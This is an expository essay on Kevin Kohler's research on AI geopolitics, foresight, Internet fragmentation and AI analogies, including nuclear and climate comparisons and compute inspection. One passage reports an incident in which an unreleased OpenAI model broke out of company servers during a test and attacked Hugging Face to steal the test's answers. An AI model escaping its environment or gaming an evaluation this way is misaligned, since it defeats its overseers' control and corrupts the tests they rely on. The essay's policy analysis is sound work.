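# Kevin Kohler on AI geopolitics, catastrophic risk and long-run futures

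## Kevin Kohler's career and his work on security policy

Kevin Kohler is a researcher in Geneva who works on risk management, foresight and technology policy. He writes Machinocene, a newsletter on Substack. Much of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI) over the long run, including how states compete over it, what catastrophes it could cause and what sort of economy might follow. He often compares AI to other things, including nuclear fission, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the brain, the neocortex (the outer layer of the mammalian brain) and aliens, and a 2024 post discusses such analogies directly. Earlier, he wrote about disasters, planning methods and the politics of the Internet, partly for Swiss government clients.

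### Career

From 2019 to 2022 Kohler worked at the Center for Security Studies (CSS), a think tank for Swiss and international security policy at the technical university ETH Zurich. He was a researcher in its Risk and Resilience Team in 2020 and a senior researcher by August 2022. His work there covered disaster risk, cybersecurity policy and strategic foresight, according to *Kevin Kohler*, a profile by foraus, the Swiss think tank that made him a policy fellow for science and technology. He also wrote for a wider public in those years. Swissinfo's *Kevin Kohler & Nicolas Zahn*, an author page at the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, lists him as a co-author with Zahn, then a project manager at the Swiss Digital Initiative.

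In December 2022 Kohler moved to the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting. He worked there until 2024 as an insights specialist on the Global Risks team and managed the Global Future Council on Complex Risks, an expert group. These details come from the Roots of Progress Institute's *Kevin Kohler*, a profile in his own words. The institute supports writers on progress and took him on as a fellow. The profile lists no employer after 2024. It points readers to his newsletter and to an essay, "Calvin Among the Machines".

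In the same profile, Kohler calls himself a "Swiss army knife" type of researcher, comfortable with fuzzy questions that fall between fields. He has chosen to study the long-term transition to what he calls a "machine-dominated economy and society". He thinks researchers have underexplored many aspects, models and analogies of this transition, or have explored them only within their own disciplines. He wants to contribute research that will make the transition "expand human flourishing". He more or less takes the transition for granted and is concerned with how it goes.

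### AI in disaster management

His first CSS publication on AI, *Integrating AI into Civil Protection* (Kohler and Scharte, 2020), looked much less far ahead. Kohler wrote it with Benjamin Scharte, who headed his team. The four-page policy analysis appeared in April 2020, the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic. It discusses how AI could help with civil protection, the public management of collective dangers such as extreme weather, pandemics, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents. It surveys existing tools, mostly for wildfires and infectious diseases, but does not test them.

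Software can help fight wildfires, for example, by searching satellite pictures, drone footage or webcam images for signs of fire. Early detection gives crews a better chance of arriving while the fire is still small enough to put out. If it spreads anyway, a modelling tool such as FARSITE uses the terrain, weather and available fuel to predict its path, which helps firefighters decide where to clear firebreaks. In California, a research project called WIFIRE built a web platform that runs such simulations in real time, and the Los Angeles Fire Department and more than a hundred local rescue services used it. Kohler and Scharte do not credit all of this to AI. Both NASA and the European Forest Fire Information System relied on handcrafted rules to find active fires in satellite data, while machine learning was used for tasks such as classifying land cover and spotting smoke on webcams.

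Kohler and Scharte warned that many AI-enabled drones and robots could not yet perform well in extreme weather or with degraded communications, and a large fire can easily bring both. A crew that has planned around a drone's view of the fire front may lose that view halfway through. The paper therefore recommends stress-testing people and machines together in simulated disasters. Machine learning also has few past cases of rare, severe events to learn from, so a system may do well on ordinary fires and badly on unprecedented ones.

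Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, had already failed at disease surveillance. It tried to track seasonal influenza from people's online searches, but the searches contained too much misleading noise and the programme ended in 2015. Kohler and Scharte saw more promise in hybrid systems that combine AI filtering of news with travel patterns and expert assessment. Three of these, BlueDot, Metabiota and HealthMap, alerted their clients to a new virus in Wuhan before the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. This is decent evidence that such systems are fast but weaker evidence that they can replace people, since rumours among Chinese doctors also reached the West through personal contact and human analysts still had to judge how serious an automated alert was.

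Perhaps the most durable worry in Kohler and Scharte's paper is that automation will erode operators' skills. Drawing on a December 2019 report by a Swiss government working group, they write that when AI monitors and regulates an electricity grid, the staff become more passive and slowly lose their understanding of the system. Yet the same staff must take over after a malfunction or a large cyberattack. Better AI does not remove this problem and may worsen it, because operators get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable.

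Kohler and Scharte's recommendations are mostly institutional. Fire brigades, police, health services, cantons and the federal government should pool their data, now held in separate silos, in common formats. The public administration is short of machine-learning skills and should work with universities and companies. In critical infrastructure, safety should come before speed of deployment. Kohler and Scharte also wanted any successor to the Sendai Framework, the United Nations agreement on disaster risk for 2015 to 2030, to have states share data about the hazards themselves and about which policies they tried. Under Sendai, states report mainly their losses and strategies.

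The paper's description of AI as severely restricted in common-sense reasoning and in learning abstract concepts from a few examples was fair in early 2020 but doesn't fit today's general-purpose models. The complaint about data has held up better. In December 2025 a group of scientists delivered a review of AI in crisis management to the European Commission. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) reports that the group saw the greatest potential in standardised, data-intensive tasks. *New EU report* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), adds that the group warned of a fragmented European data landscape. Robots have meanwhile moved closer to use in the field. The European Union's Civil Protection Knowledge Network describes the CARMA project, which is developing AI-enabled ground vehicles to work alongside first responders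 in hazardous places.

### Strategic foresight and its limits

Kohler's next long report, *Strategic Foresight* (2021), reviews methods that planners can use to reduce an organisation's uncertainty about the future. Two Swiss federal bodies commissioned it, one for civil protection and one for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Kohler uses the term for everything from statistical forecasts to science fiction. He separates foresight from policy, in that foresight can inform a plan but does not determine it.

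Kohler thinks looking ahead is worthwhile even though predictions often turn out badly, partly because governments shape the future whether they look ahead or not. In 1843 some members of the US Congress abstained from voting on money for Samuel Morse's first telegraph line because they did not understand the technology. The 89 representatives who voted yes probably did not foresee what they were helping to start. Another reason is the Collingridge dilemma, a standard idea in the study of technology. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but cannot yet see its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the infrastructure, training and supply chains built around it make change expensive.

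Two terms describe the largest of these dangers. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm on a worldwide scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Kohler's report describes Proud Prophet, a nuclear war game the US government played in June 1983, which ended with the Soviet Union, Europe and the United States largely destroyed and about a billion people dead. A real war of that kind would be a global catastrophe, and it would also be an existential one if the survivors could never rebuild. Kohler's CSS work generally uses the looser phrase "low probability, high impact" risks, which also covers much smaller national emergencies.

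Kohler borrows a five-level scale from researchers on decision-making under uncertainty. At level 5, planners have no idea what could happen. They reach level 4 when they can describe several scenarios, level 3 when they can rank them by likelihood, and level 2 when they can attach probabilities to them. At level 1, one future is clear enough that planners only need to check how much small changes would change it. Different methods suit different steps. For example, creative workshops help planners move from level 5 to level 4, and forecasting helps with the later steps.

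Forecasting works only over short periods, though. Kohler cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, who found that the accuracy of experts' predictions in geopolitics and economics declines towards chance at about five years. Forecasters also tend to overrate their own accuracy. The futurist Ray Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his technology predictions for 2009 at least essentially correct, whereas an independent assessment found 27 per cent true and another 15 per cent weakly true. Kohler concludes that forecasting events five or more years ahead is not feasible, but that analysts can and should study structural shifts and their implications. By that standard, nobody can usefully date the milestones of a machine-dominated economy, his later subject, decades ahead, and any case for expecting such an economy has to rest on slow forces such as incentives and competition.

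He names one such force in the report, long and intense economic or military competition. Following the political scientist Allan Dafoe, he argues that it favours whatever combinations of technology and organisation win. Because states have no authority above them, it is very hard to suppress a dangerous but useful technology everywhere for a long time. But some protective measures need only one capable state or group of states, and he suggests putting those first. His example is a standing capacity to make mRNA vaccines, which would protect the world with much less coordination than stricter safety checks in every country's laboratories.

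Rare dangers also complicate the scoring of forecasts, and here the report has a small worked example. Suppose a pandemic virus acquires 20,000 mutations, four of which make it substantially more dangerous. Virologist A always predicts "harmless" and is wrong 4 times. Virologist B flags 20 mutations, including the four dangerous ones, and so is wrong 16 times. On plain accuracy A wins, and A also wins on the Brier score, the usual measure for political forecasts, which averages the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. But A is a fire alarm that never rings. The F1 score corrects for this by combining precision P, the share of alarms that were right, with recall R, the share of real dangers that the forecaster caught:

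F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

B has a precision of 4/20, or 0.2, and a recall of 1, which gives a score of about 0.33. A has a recall of 0 and scores 0. The example is artificial, and it leaves out the consequences of B's sixteen false alarms, which a civil protection office would want to know.

Kohler recommends monitoring risk factors and near accidents for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, because a few extreme cases cause most of the damage and a decade without a major incident is little evidence that the risk is low. He advises holding closed workshops rather than open ones, since brainstorming new ways to misuse a pathogen can give someone the idea. He also recommends crisis exercises, and teams that play the attacker to find out how an outsider might obtain dangerous material.

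### One Internet or several

Kohler's last big CSS report, *One, Two, or Two Hundred Internets?* (2022), is mainly about competition between states. In it, he asked whether the Internet would remain global, split into American-led and Chinese-led halves, or break up into national segments. He reviewed 36 articles from journals, think tanks and news outlets, examined Russia as a case study, and analysed two proposals for redesigning the Internet's basic rules: New IP, from the Chinese company Huawei, and SCION, from ETH Zurich itself.

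The review found that writers use "fragmentation" to mean many things, most often state censorship, and nearly always as a complaint. It measures the debate, so it cannot show how far the network has actually split. Kohler's more useful contribution is to distinguish two processes. Fragmentation, the break-up into national segments, arises because the network is global while governments' authority stops at their borders. Bifurcation, the split in two, comes from the rivalry between the United States and China, which involves different incentives.

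A new network gains most by connecting to the largest existing one, so Kohler thought it unlikely that Huawei or China would deliberately build something incompatible. The largest network has the least to lose by refusing to connect. Early in the twentieth century, the British Marconi company, which dominated radio on ships, would not exchange messages with equipment from its German competitor Telefunken, citing a technical obstacle that did not exist. Kohler saw the United States using its position in a similar way, by legal means. American firms dominated the market for chips that connect phones to 5G networks, so after US sanctions Huawei, often described as the world leader in 5G, could not offer 5G on its own smartphones. He added that such pressure gives China more reason to build separate supply chains.

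His main proposal is a "neutral public core" of basic services that would keep working for everyone regardless of geopolitical conflict, an idea he takes from a Dutch government advisory council. The most important of these services is the domain name system, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. ICANN, which manages the system's top level, is a non-profit organisation in California and therefore falls under US law. Kohler suggests moving its legal seat to a permanently neutral country such as Switzerland, or giving it the kind of immunity Switzerland grants the International Committee of the Red Cross. He draws on a 2021 CSS report on neutrality in cyberspace that he wrote with Sean Cordey.

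He acknowledges that the United States has opposed handing over full control and that ICANN's bylaws require its principal office to be in Los Angeles County. He also acknowledges that the legal argument is untested, because no state has declared that cutting a country at war out of the domain name system would breach the law of neutrality. His smaller recommendations include that democracies should resist attempts to replace the Internet Protocol through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and that the agency should publish its discussions. He also recommends that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets most of the technical standards, offer training and grants to groups that rarely take part.

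Kohler is more critical of SCION than one might expect from a colleague at the same university. He praises its security, but warns that its naming system could make it easier for governments to run national versions of the domain name system, which might lead to censorship. He also doubts that better engineering is enough. South Korea once required its own certificate system for online banking. The system was more secure than many others, but it did not work with new foreign browsers and phones, the public turned against it, and the government dropped the requirement in 2017. Kohler offers this as a warning about what could happen if SCION caught on only in Switzerland, though he concedes that the "analogy has its flaws".

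## Why Kohler compares AI with many things, and the objection to analogies

Kohler returned to the flaws of analogies two years later, this time looking at comparisons that use something familiar to draw conclusions about AI. His *Analysis of key AI analogies* (2024) covers seven of them, from nuclear fission to aliens. He published it on 30 June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, and put longer versions on Machinocene.

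### Kohler's method and his reasons

For each analogy, Kohler states the basic idea, names well-known people who use it, and lists some similarities and differences between AI and the thing it is compared to. He lists 30 similarities and 41 differences across the seven analogies. Electricity has the lowest ratio of similarities to differences, at two to seven, although he lists 21 occasions between 2016 and 2024 on which the computer scientist Andrew Ng used it. Elon Musk appears under two analogies because he has compared AI both to an extra layer of the brain and to nuclear weapons. Kohler does not rank the analogies or recommend one.

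Kohler studies analogies partly because they have practical effects. People who want an international institution for AI often ask for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, or an "IPCC for AI", after the United Nations panel on climate science. The first name suggests that the world needs shared research, and the second that it needs an agreed account of the evidence. Analogies also affect legal decisions, and Kohler thinks they can sway policymakers at critical moments. In his experience, experts from different fields start from wildly different analogies. That is a personal impression, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of people who work on AI governance, gives it some support. It lists analogies to other technologies, institutions and policy areas among the ways these people cope with the subject's complexity.

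Kohler argues that analogies are also useful at the start of an open-ended problem, when nobody has a model of the system and it is unclear which questions, risks or opportunities deserve attention. This is level 5 on the scale in his foresight report, where planners have no idea what could happen. An analogy can help them describe some scenarios. He adds that analogies help advocates explain complicated ideas.

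Kohler warns that no precedent comes close to matching AI across more than 50 governance-relevant dimensions. These are features of a technology that affect how people can govern it, such as who can build it or how easily inspectors can detect it. Kohler does not list them. He writes that someone who relies on one analogy will have blind spots, become overconfident and force events into a pattern chosen in advance.

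### Hinton's change of mind

Kohler also thinks that a change of analogy can change a person's whole view of AI. His example is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and belongs to the school of AI research inspired by the brain. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than brains. In May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as having "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. That month he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite noticed because the aliens spoke such good English. He has also given a talk at MIT called *Living with Alien Beings*.

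It is not clear that the analogy with aliens shaped Hinton's view. The reasons he gave, as Brown reports them, concern how digital systems operate. Many copies of one model can run on different machines and share what each learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly to the next person. He also said that the models knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any human, despite having far fewer connections than a brain. Anyone can assess these claims without thinking about aliens. My reading of the order of events would be wrong if the brain comparison had kept Hinton's expectations low. That is possible, since a researcher who takes the brain as the standard may expect machines to fall short until they resemble it more closely.

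### How metaphors affect policy

Matthijs Maas's literature review *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, has more on how analogies affect policy. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups. Each analogy directs policymakers towards some problems and away from others, as these examples from his list show.

| What the analogy concerns | Example | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
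|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Opacity and weak accountability |
| How AI works | Autocomplete on steroids | Bias and fundamental limits |
| How people relate to AI | An animal | Protection from abuse, and legal liability |
| What people use AI for | The new electricity | Use across industries, and inequality |
| What side effects AI has | A toxin in society | Damage to online information |

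Maas finds such effects at every stage, from research to the courts. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected comparing people with machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that might think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. In the United States, the armed forces described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea, air and space, and this description supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

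The choice of analogy can greatly affect how a court rules, as a copyright dispute over image generators shows. People suing the makers called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the training images. Critics answered that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The makers look like infringers if a court accepts the collage analogy, but they may have done nothing that copyright law forbids if it accepts the inspector analogy. The two sides also disagree about a fact, what the models store, and only examining the models can settle that.

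Experiments suggest that metaphors have modest effects on the public. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read about it as a "virus", though a majority in both groups favoured those policies. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested 815 people in the United States for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Most of them read articles about language models or recommendation systems, either in wording that gave the software human traits, such as "how they think", or in neutral wording. They answered questions before and after reading about issues such as job losses and human control over AI. The wording made little or no difference to their answers. A separate group of 97 read explicit warnings about the dangers of AI, and their views changed substantially. These results give some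 reason to doubt that a passing metaphor does much by itself, although the experiment tested human-like wording rather than full analogies, and a single sitting cannot show the effect of hearing the same comparison for years.

### Barnett's objection

Kohler acknowledges in his post that others, including the AI risk writer Matthew Barnett, had already criticised analogies on the same forum. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that people often use analogies as arguments when they are only illustrations. He collected ten examples, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that building AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Even if the speaker doesn't intend it, such a comparison can give listeners a detailed picture of how AI will behave when the similarity supports very little of it.

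People also choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. One example like the chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-trained AI could turn out dangerous. To show that this is likely, she needs a reason to think that AI resembles chimpanzees more than dogs, and she could state that reason directly, without the analogy.

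Barnett also sees a double standard. Cotra rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because programmers design Google Maps and write the code that determines what it does, whereas developers do not produce modern AI that way. Barnett agrees with her, but wants people who worry about AI to examine their own analogies as strictly. Such analogies are still in use. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports Hinton's version, in which people should worry unless they know that the cub won't turn on them. Hinton's point is partly about the burden of proof, so it does not depend on most tiger cubs turning on their owners.

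Barnett accepts analogies for explaining a new concept or conveying a mental picture. He also accepts them as part of a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens, provided that the person looks for all the relevant cases and not just the frightening ones. Otherwise he wants direct arguments about AI itself. He expects people to shape AIs to fill human roles, train them on human data and oversee them more and more closely, but he calls this a picture and not an argument.

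David Manheim criticised that alternative in the comments. He argued that the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, and that nobody has a theory of how they will think that could predict their behaviour. Barnett called his expectation a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but Manheim answered that this also rests on intuition, which is full of metaphors, and that an explicit analogy at least lets readers see the argument. This is a good point against Barnett's confidence in his own picture, but it does not show that the chimpanzee is a better analogy for AI than the dog.

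Chris Leong, another commenter, argued that most people need something concrete, so a side that gave up analogies would lose the public debate. He suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between them. He also defended the chimpanzee analogy as a correction for people who assume that good "parenting" will produce a moral AI. Barnett replied that appearances can deceive, but he saw no strong reason to think they do here. Another commenter, RobertM, valued analogies as a fast way to find where two people's expectations differ.

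Another reader disagreed with Barnett and thought people should ask whether the specific point of a comparison holds, rather than whether AI is "like" an alien overall. The reader's example was physics textbooks, which compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings. This is harmless because the comparison makes a specific point. Barnett agreed with much of this, but said that in his experience readers objected far more to comparisons with domestic animals than to comparisons with aliens.

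### Whether several analogies are better than one

Kohler's method resembles Leong's suggestion, but with seven analogies instead of two. It addresses the crudest kind of selection, because anyone who reads his entry on aliens also learns that AI comes from humans and has learned from human culture, which is much of what Barnett thinks the alien comparison leaves out. But Kohler chose analogies that were already prominent, and a comparison can become prominent because it is vivid. His seven include no child, corporation or pet, so they still omit the golden retriever comparison.

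The seven analogies are also not seven independent pieces of evidence. Kohler's entries on the brain and the neocortex both mention that chips are much faster than neurons and that a few large companies own most of the computing power. If the two analogies support the same conclusion, these shared facts may be the reason. The seven also don't form the kind of reference class Barnett wants. For example, nobody has ever met an alien civilisation, so there is no record of how such encounters turn out.

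There is some evidence that using several analogies in a disciplined way can improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Experts working without help were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. In the structured version, experts listed similar cases, rated how similar each one was and matched its outcome to the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though those experts may have known more. Kohler lists similarities but does not rate them or match outcomes. If he is right that advanced AI has no close precedent, nobody can have direct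 experience of one.

The missing ratings matter because of how an argument by analogy works. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, another post on the forum, sets out the form, where A is AI, B is the familiar thing, C is the conclusion and ~ means "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways":

B ⇒ C  
A ~ B  
∴ A ⇒ C

In its example, cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so if AI may also do more harm than good, governments should regulate AI. A single relevant difference between cigarettes and AI can defeat this argument, however many similarities they share, but irrelevant differences can't. Kohler's entry on electricity lists both the free versions of many AI services and the growing autonomy of AI systems as differences. The free versions matter for how quickly people adopt AI, and the autonomy matters for whether they can control it. Kohler leaves readers to work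 out which differences are relevant to the conclusion they want to draw.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a related complaint that a catalogue of differences does not produce a workable model for governing AI. It proposes treating AI as an actor in society alongside states, firms and individuals, but this is hard to explain without more comparisons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more hopeful about differences. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many uses of that history did not require it to resemble AI closely. Researchers drew concepts from it, learned which policies would fail and found ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It was also useful to learn that a successful policy would not transfer to AI. Some researchers have combined features of several institutions instead of copying one, which is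 a practical reason to study more than one precedent. Hatz also notes that such work is limited because nobody can rerun history with a different policy.

Barnett accepts that an analogy can establish a possibility, so his objection does little to weaken Kohler's use of analogies to find scenarios and questions. The objection is much stronger against using the seven analogies to decide which scenario is likely. Kohler mostly avoids this, but he also says that his collection may interest policy advocates, who could easily cite the similarities from one entry and omit the differences.

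Kohler's post received only two comments, one of them an automatic summary. In the other, which Kohler did not answer, a reader liked his correction of a popular story about secrecy in wartime nuclear research. The reader pointed out that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently used the story to argue for secrecy in AI, and wondered how many other analogies were based on inaccurate history.

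## Nuclear fission and climate change: catastrophe, rivalry and international control

The secrecy story is about Leo Szilard, a physicist who urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. In the popular version, which Kohler traces to Richard Rhodes's 1986 book on the American bomb, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold results on graphite. The reactors planned at the time ran on natural uranium and needed graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons. German scientists supposedly never learned that graphite would work, so they chose heavy water, which crippled their programme. Kohler contrasts this with a 1989 book by Mark Walker, who used German sources. In Walker's account, Walther Bothe's graphite tests did mislead the Germans because his graphite was impure, but another physicist, Hanle, recognised the problem and told the army's weapons office how to make graphite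 pure enough. The office preferred heavy water mainly for economic reasons. If Walker is right, Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy in AI loses one of its precedents.

### What AI shares with nuclear fission

Kohler lists five similarities and five differences between AI and nuclear fission, a comparison several prominent people use. He counts twelve occasions in 2023 and 2024 on which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, invoked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others want a "CERN for AI" or a "Manhattan Project for AI". The IAEA inspects states' nuclear sites, CERN lets states do research together, and the Manhattan Project built a weapon in secret, so people who accept the comparison can still disagree about policy. Kohler does not choose a policy. He gives an overview of the CERN idea in a separate Machinocene essay, *CERN for AI*.

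The first similarity Kohler describes between nuclear fission and AI is the chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split more atoms. He compares this to an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. He calls the idea scientifically controversial, but thinks feedback loops in computing power, data and algorithms could lead to such an explosion.

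Physicists have a test for whether a chain reaction will grow, which Kohler does not use. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, one fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth round, so the reaction grows when k is above 1 and dies out when k is below 1. Fermi's team could measure k before anyone built a bomb. The equivalent for AI would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, which could fall as researchers use up the easy gains. Nobody has a comparably settled measurement of this.

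Kohler mostly reports what scientists think about catastrophe. Einstein and Oppenheimer voiced regrets about the bomb, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, have voiced similar concerns about AI. Kohler writes that AI scientists see a significant risk of catastrophic outcomes, comparable to nuclear war, but he gives no probability of his own.

In May 2023 hundreds of people in AI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford centre for international security, argues that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It suggests comparing AI with nuclear winter instead, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. A nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions,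 so this comparison doesn't imply a smaller danger, but it directs attention to slower and less direct harm.

Nuclear weapons also led Einstein and others to call for a world government. Kohler notes that some people have similar ideas for AI, such as a "singleton", a single power in charge of the world. He calls this view less mainstream and takes no position on it. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Kohler, or someone using his name, doubts that central control could work in space. The commenter argues that a government of the Milky Way would make sense only at something like 100,000 times the speed of light. This argument depends on distance, so it doesn't count against a world government on Earth.

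### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Fission began as a military technology and later found civilian uses, whereas private companies lead AI development and armed forces adapt their products. Nuclear weapons are too destructive to spare civilians, while engineers can design military AI to distinguish civilians from combatants. Kohler also points out that nuclear weapons have no intelligence and cannot copy or improve themselves.

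An incident in July 2026 shows why that last difference matters for arms control. Wakefield (2026) recounts in *Frontier Panic* that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way out of the company's servers during an internal test, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. A treaty on AI would have to restrain the systems' owners, as a treaty on warheads restrains governments, and also deal with systems that do things their owners never ordered.

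Kohler also finds no clear equivalent in AI to deterrence by mutual assured destruction, in which each side can still devastate the other after suffering a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. His reasons are that a state cannot easily show how powerful its AI is and that an enemy can destroy data centres.

The following March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an equivalent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Kohler lists one of the three, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, among the people who compare AI to nuclear weapons. The proposal uses Kohler's objection in its favour, since the weakness of data centres makes the threat of sabotage credible.

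But it answers only half of his objection. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack, which everyone can see. Sabotage, by contrast, has to happen while a project is still under way, so rivals must find the project, judge how advanced it is and trust their judgment enough to act. If states cannot easily show how strong their AI is, they cannot easily show that they are holding back either. A government may strike too early because it wrongly suspects that a rival has a secret lead, and hiding or fortifying data centres weakens the deterrent.

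AI may also weaken existing nuclear deterrence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) considers a counterforce attack, in which one power tries to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Such an attack has long been too dangerous to try because some weapons would survive, but Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could change that. Much would depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In a paper on cybersecurity, Bonfanti and Kohler (2020) expected AI to strengthen both, and warned that states in particular would find the changes hard to govern.

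### What an inspector could count

International control of nuclear technology has focused on two bottlenecks, uranium enrichment and plutonium production. Kohler notes that people propose similar controls on AI hardware because few companies make it. He also argues that any given level of AI capability becomes easier to obtain as chips and algorithms improve. The worked example below, including its numbers, is not from Kohler.

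An inspector at a plutonium plant does a kind of bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should then hold 110. If the inspector measures 109, one kilogram is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. One missing kilogram may be a measurement error, but a loss every year would concern the inspector.

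Chips fit this ledger fairly well, since they are physical objects and an inspector can record their serial numbers. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The inspector therefore knows that this data centre could have trained such a model, but the chips could instead have spent the 90 days answering customers' questions. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but they cannot tell what a chip was used for by examining it. To find out, the inspector would need the operator's records, which contain commercial secrets.

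Counting data centres helps with the largest sites, which need a lot of power and are hard to hide. But 10,000 chips might draw about 15 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres.

A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, a job that first took 10,000 chips could be done with 1,250 three years later. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like that. Kohler's point about proliferation matters most here, because negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that the treaty only delays the spread of each capability.

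The bookkeeping fails completely for model weights, the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Suppose a laboratory starts with one model, receives none, declares no shipments and still has one at the end. The equation gives a missing amount of zero, even if a thief has copied the model. An inspector can confirm that a file is the one the laboratory declared, but cannot show that no other copy exists.

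AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that access to AI is harder for governments to restrict than access to nuclear technology. That is clearly true of model weights and less true of advanced chips. The article also says that AI is not itself a weapon. AI may help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, but so may more physicists with doctorates, and governments don't regulate doctorates as they do weapons. The comparison is fair for AI that gives advice but weaker for AI that can carry out an attack.

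Even for chips, inspection would need rivals to cooperate over bottlenecks that they now use against each other. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, which chips and data centres need. China has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to refine them. Just Security describes both countries' restrictions as instruments of statecraft. Writing about Huawei and 5G in 2022, Kohler warned that American pressure gave China more reason to build its own supply chains. If China does the same for AI chips, inspectors will have more factories to watch and probably less access to them.

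### The comparison with climate change

Climate change offers a different model of international control, which starts with an agreed account of the evidence. Kohler again lists five similarities and five differences. Both problems are complex, with feedback loops that make them hard to predict. The spread of AI through society creates more places where something can go wrong, much as climate change makes dangerous weather more frequent or intense. Both problems also involve very large companies and public fears about existential risk.

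The remaining similarity is the free-rider problem. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while everyone benefits, so each country would prefer the others to cut. Kohler does take the position here that some global cooperation is needed to prevent AI arms races and misuse by criminals, but he does not say which institution should organise it or whether that institution should have powers of inspection. Restraint may be harder to arrange for AI than for emissions, because a country that holds back may also fall behind a military rival.

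Kohler notes that climate scientists largely agree about the cause of warming, while AI researchers disagree more about risks and future effects. Climate scientists study the whole planet, mostly from universities and public networks, whereas AI experts mostly study individual products, often for the companies that make them. Climate targets reach to 2100, while national AI strategies usually look about ten years ahead, and AI changes much faster.

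Kohler adds that the climate debate favours a "prophet" vision of living within limits, while the AI debate favours a "wizard" vision of rapid growth. Such attitudes can change. Before about 1970, he writes, people tended to expect that humans would control the climate and worried little about warming it by accident.

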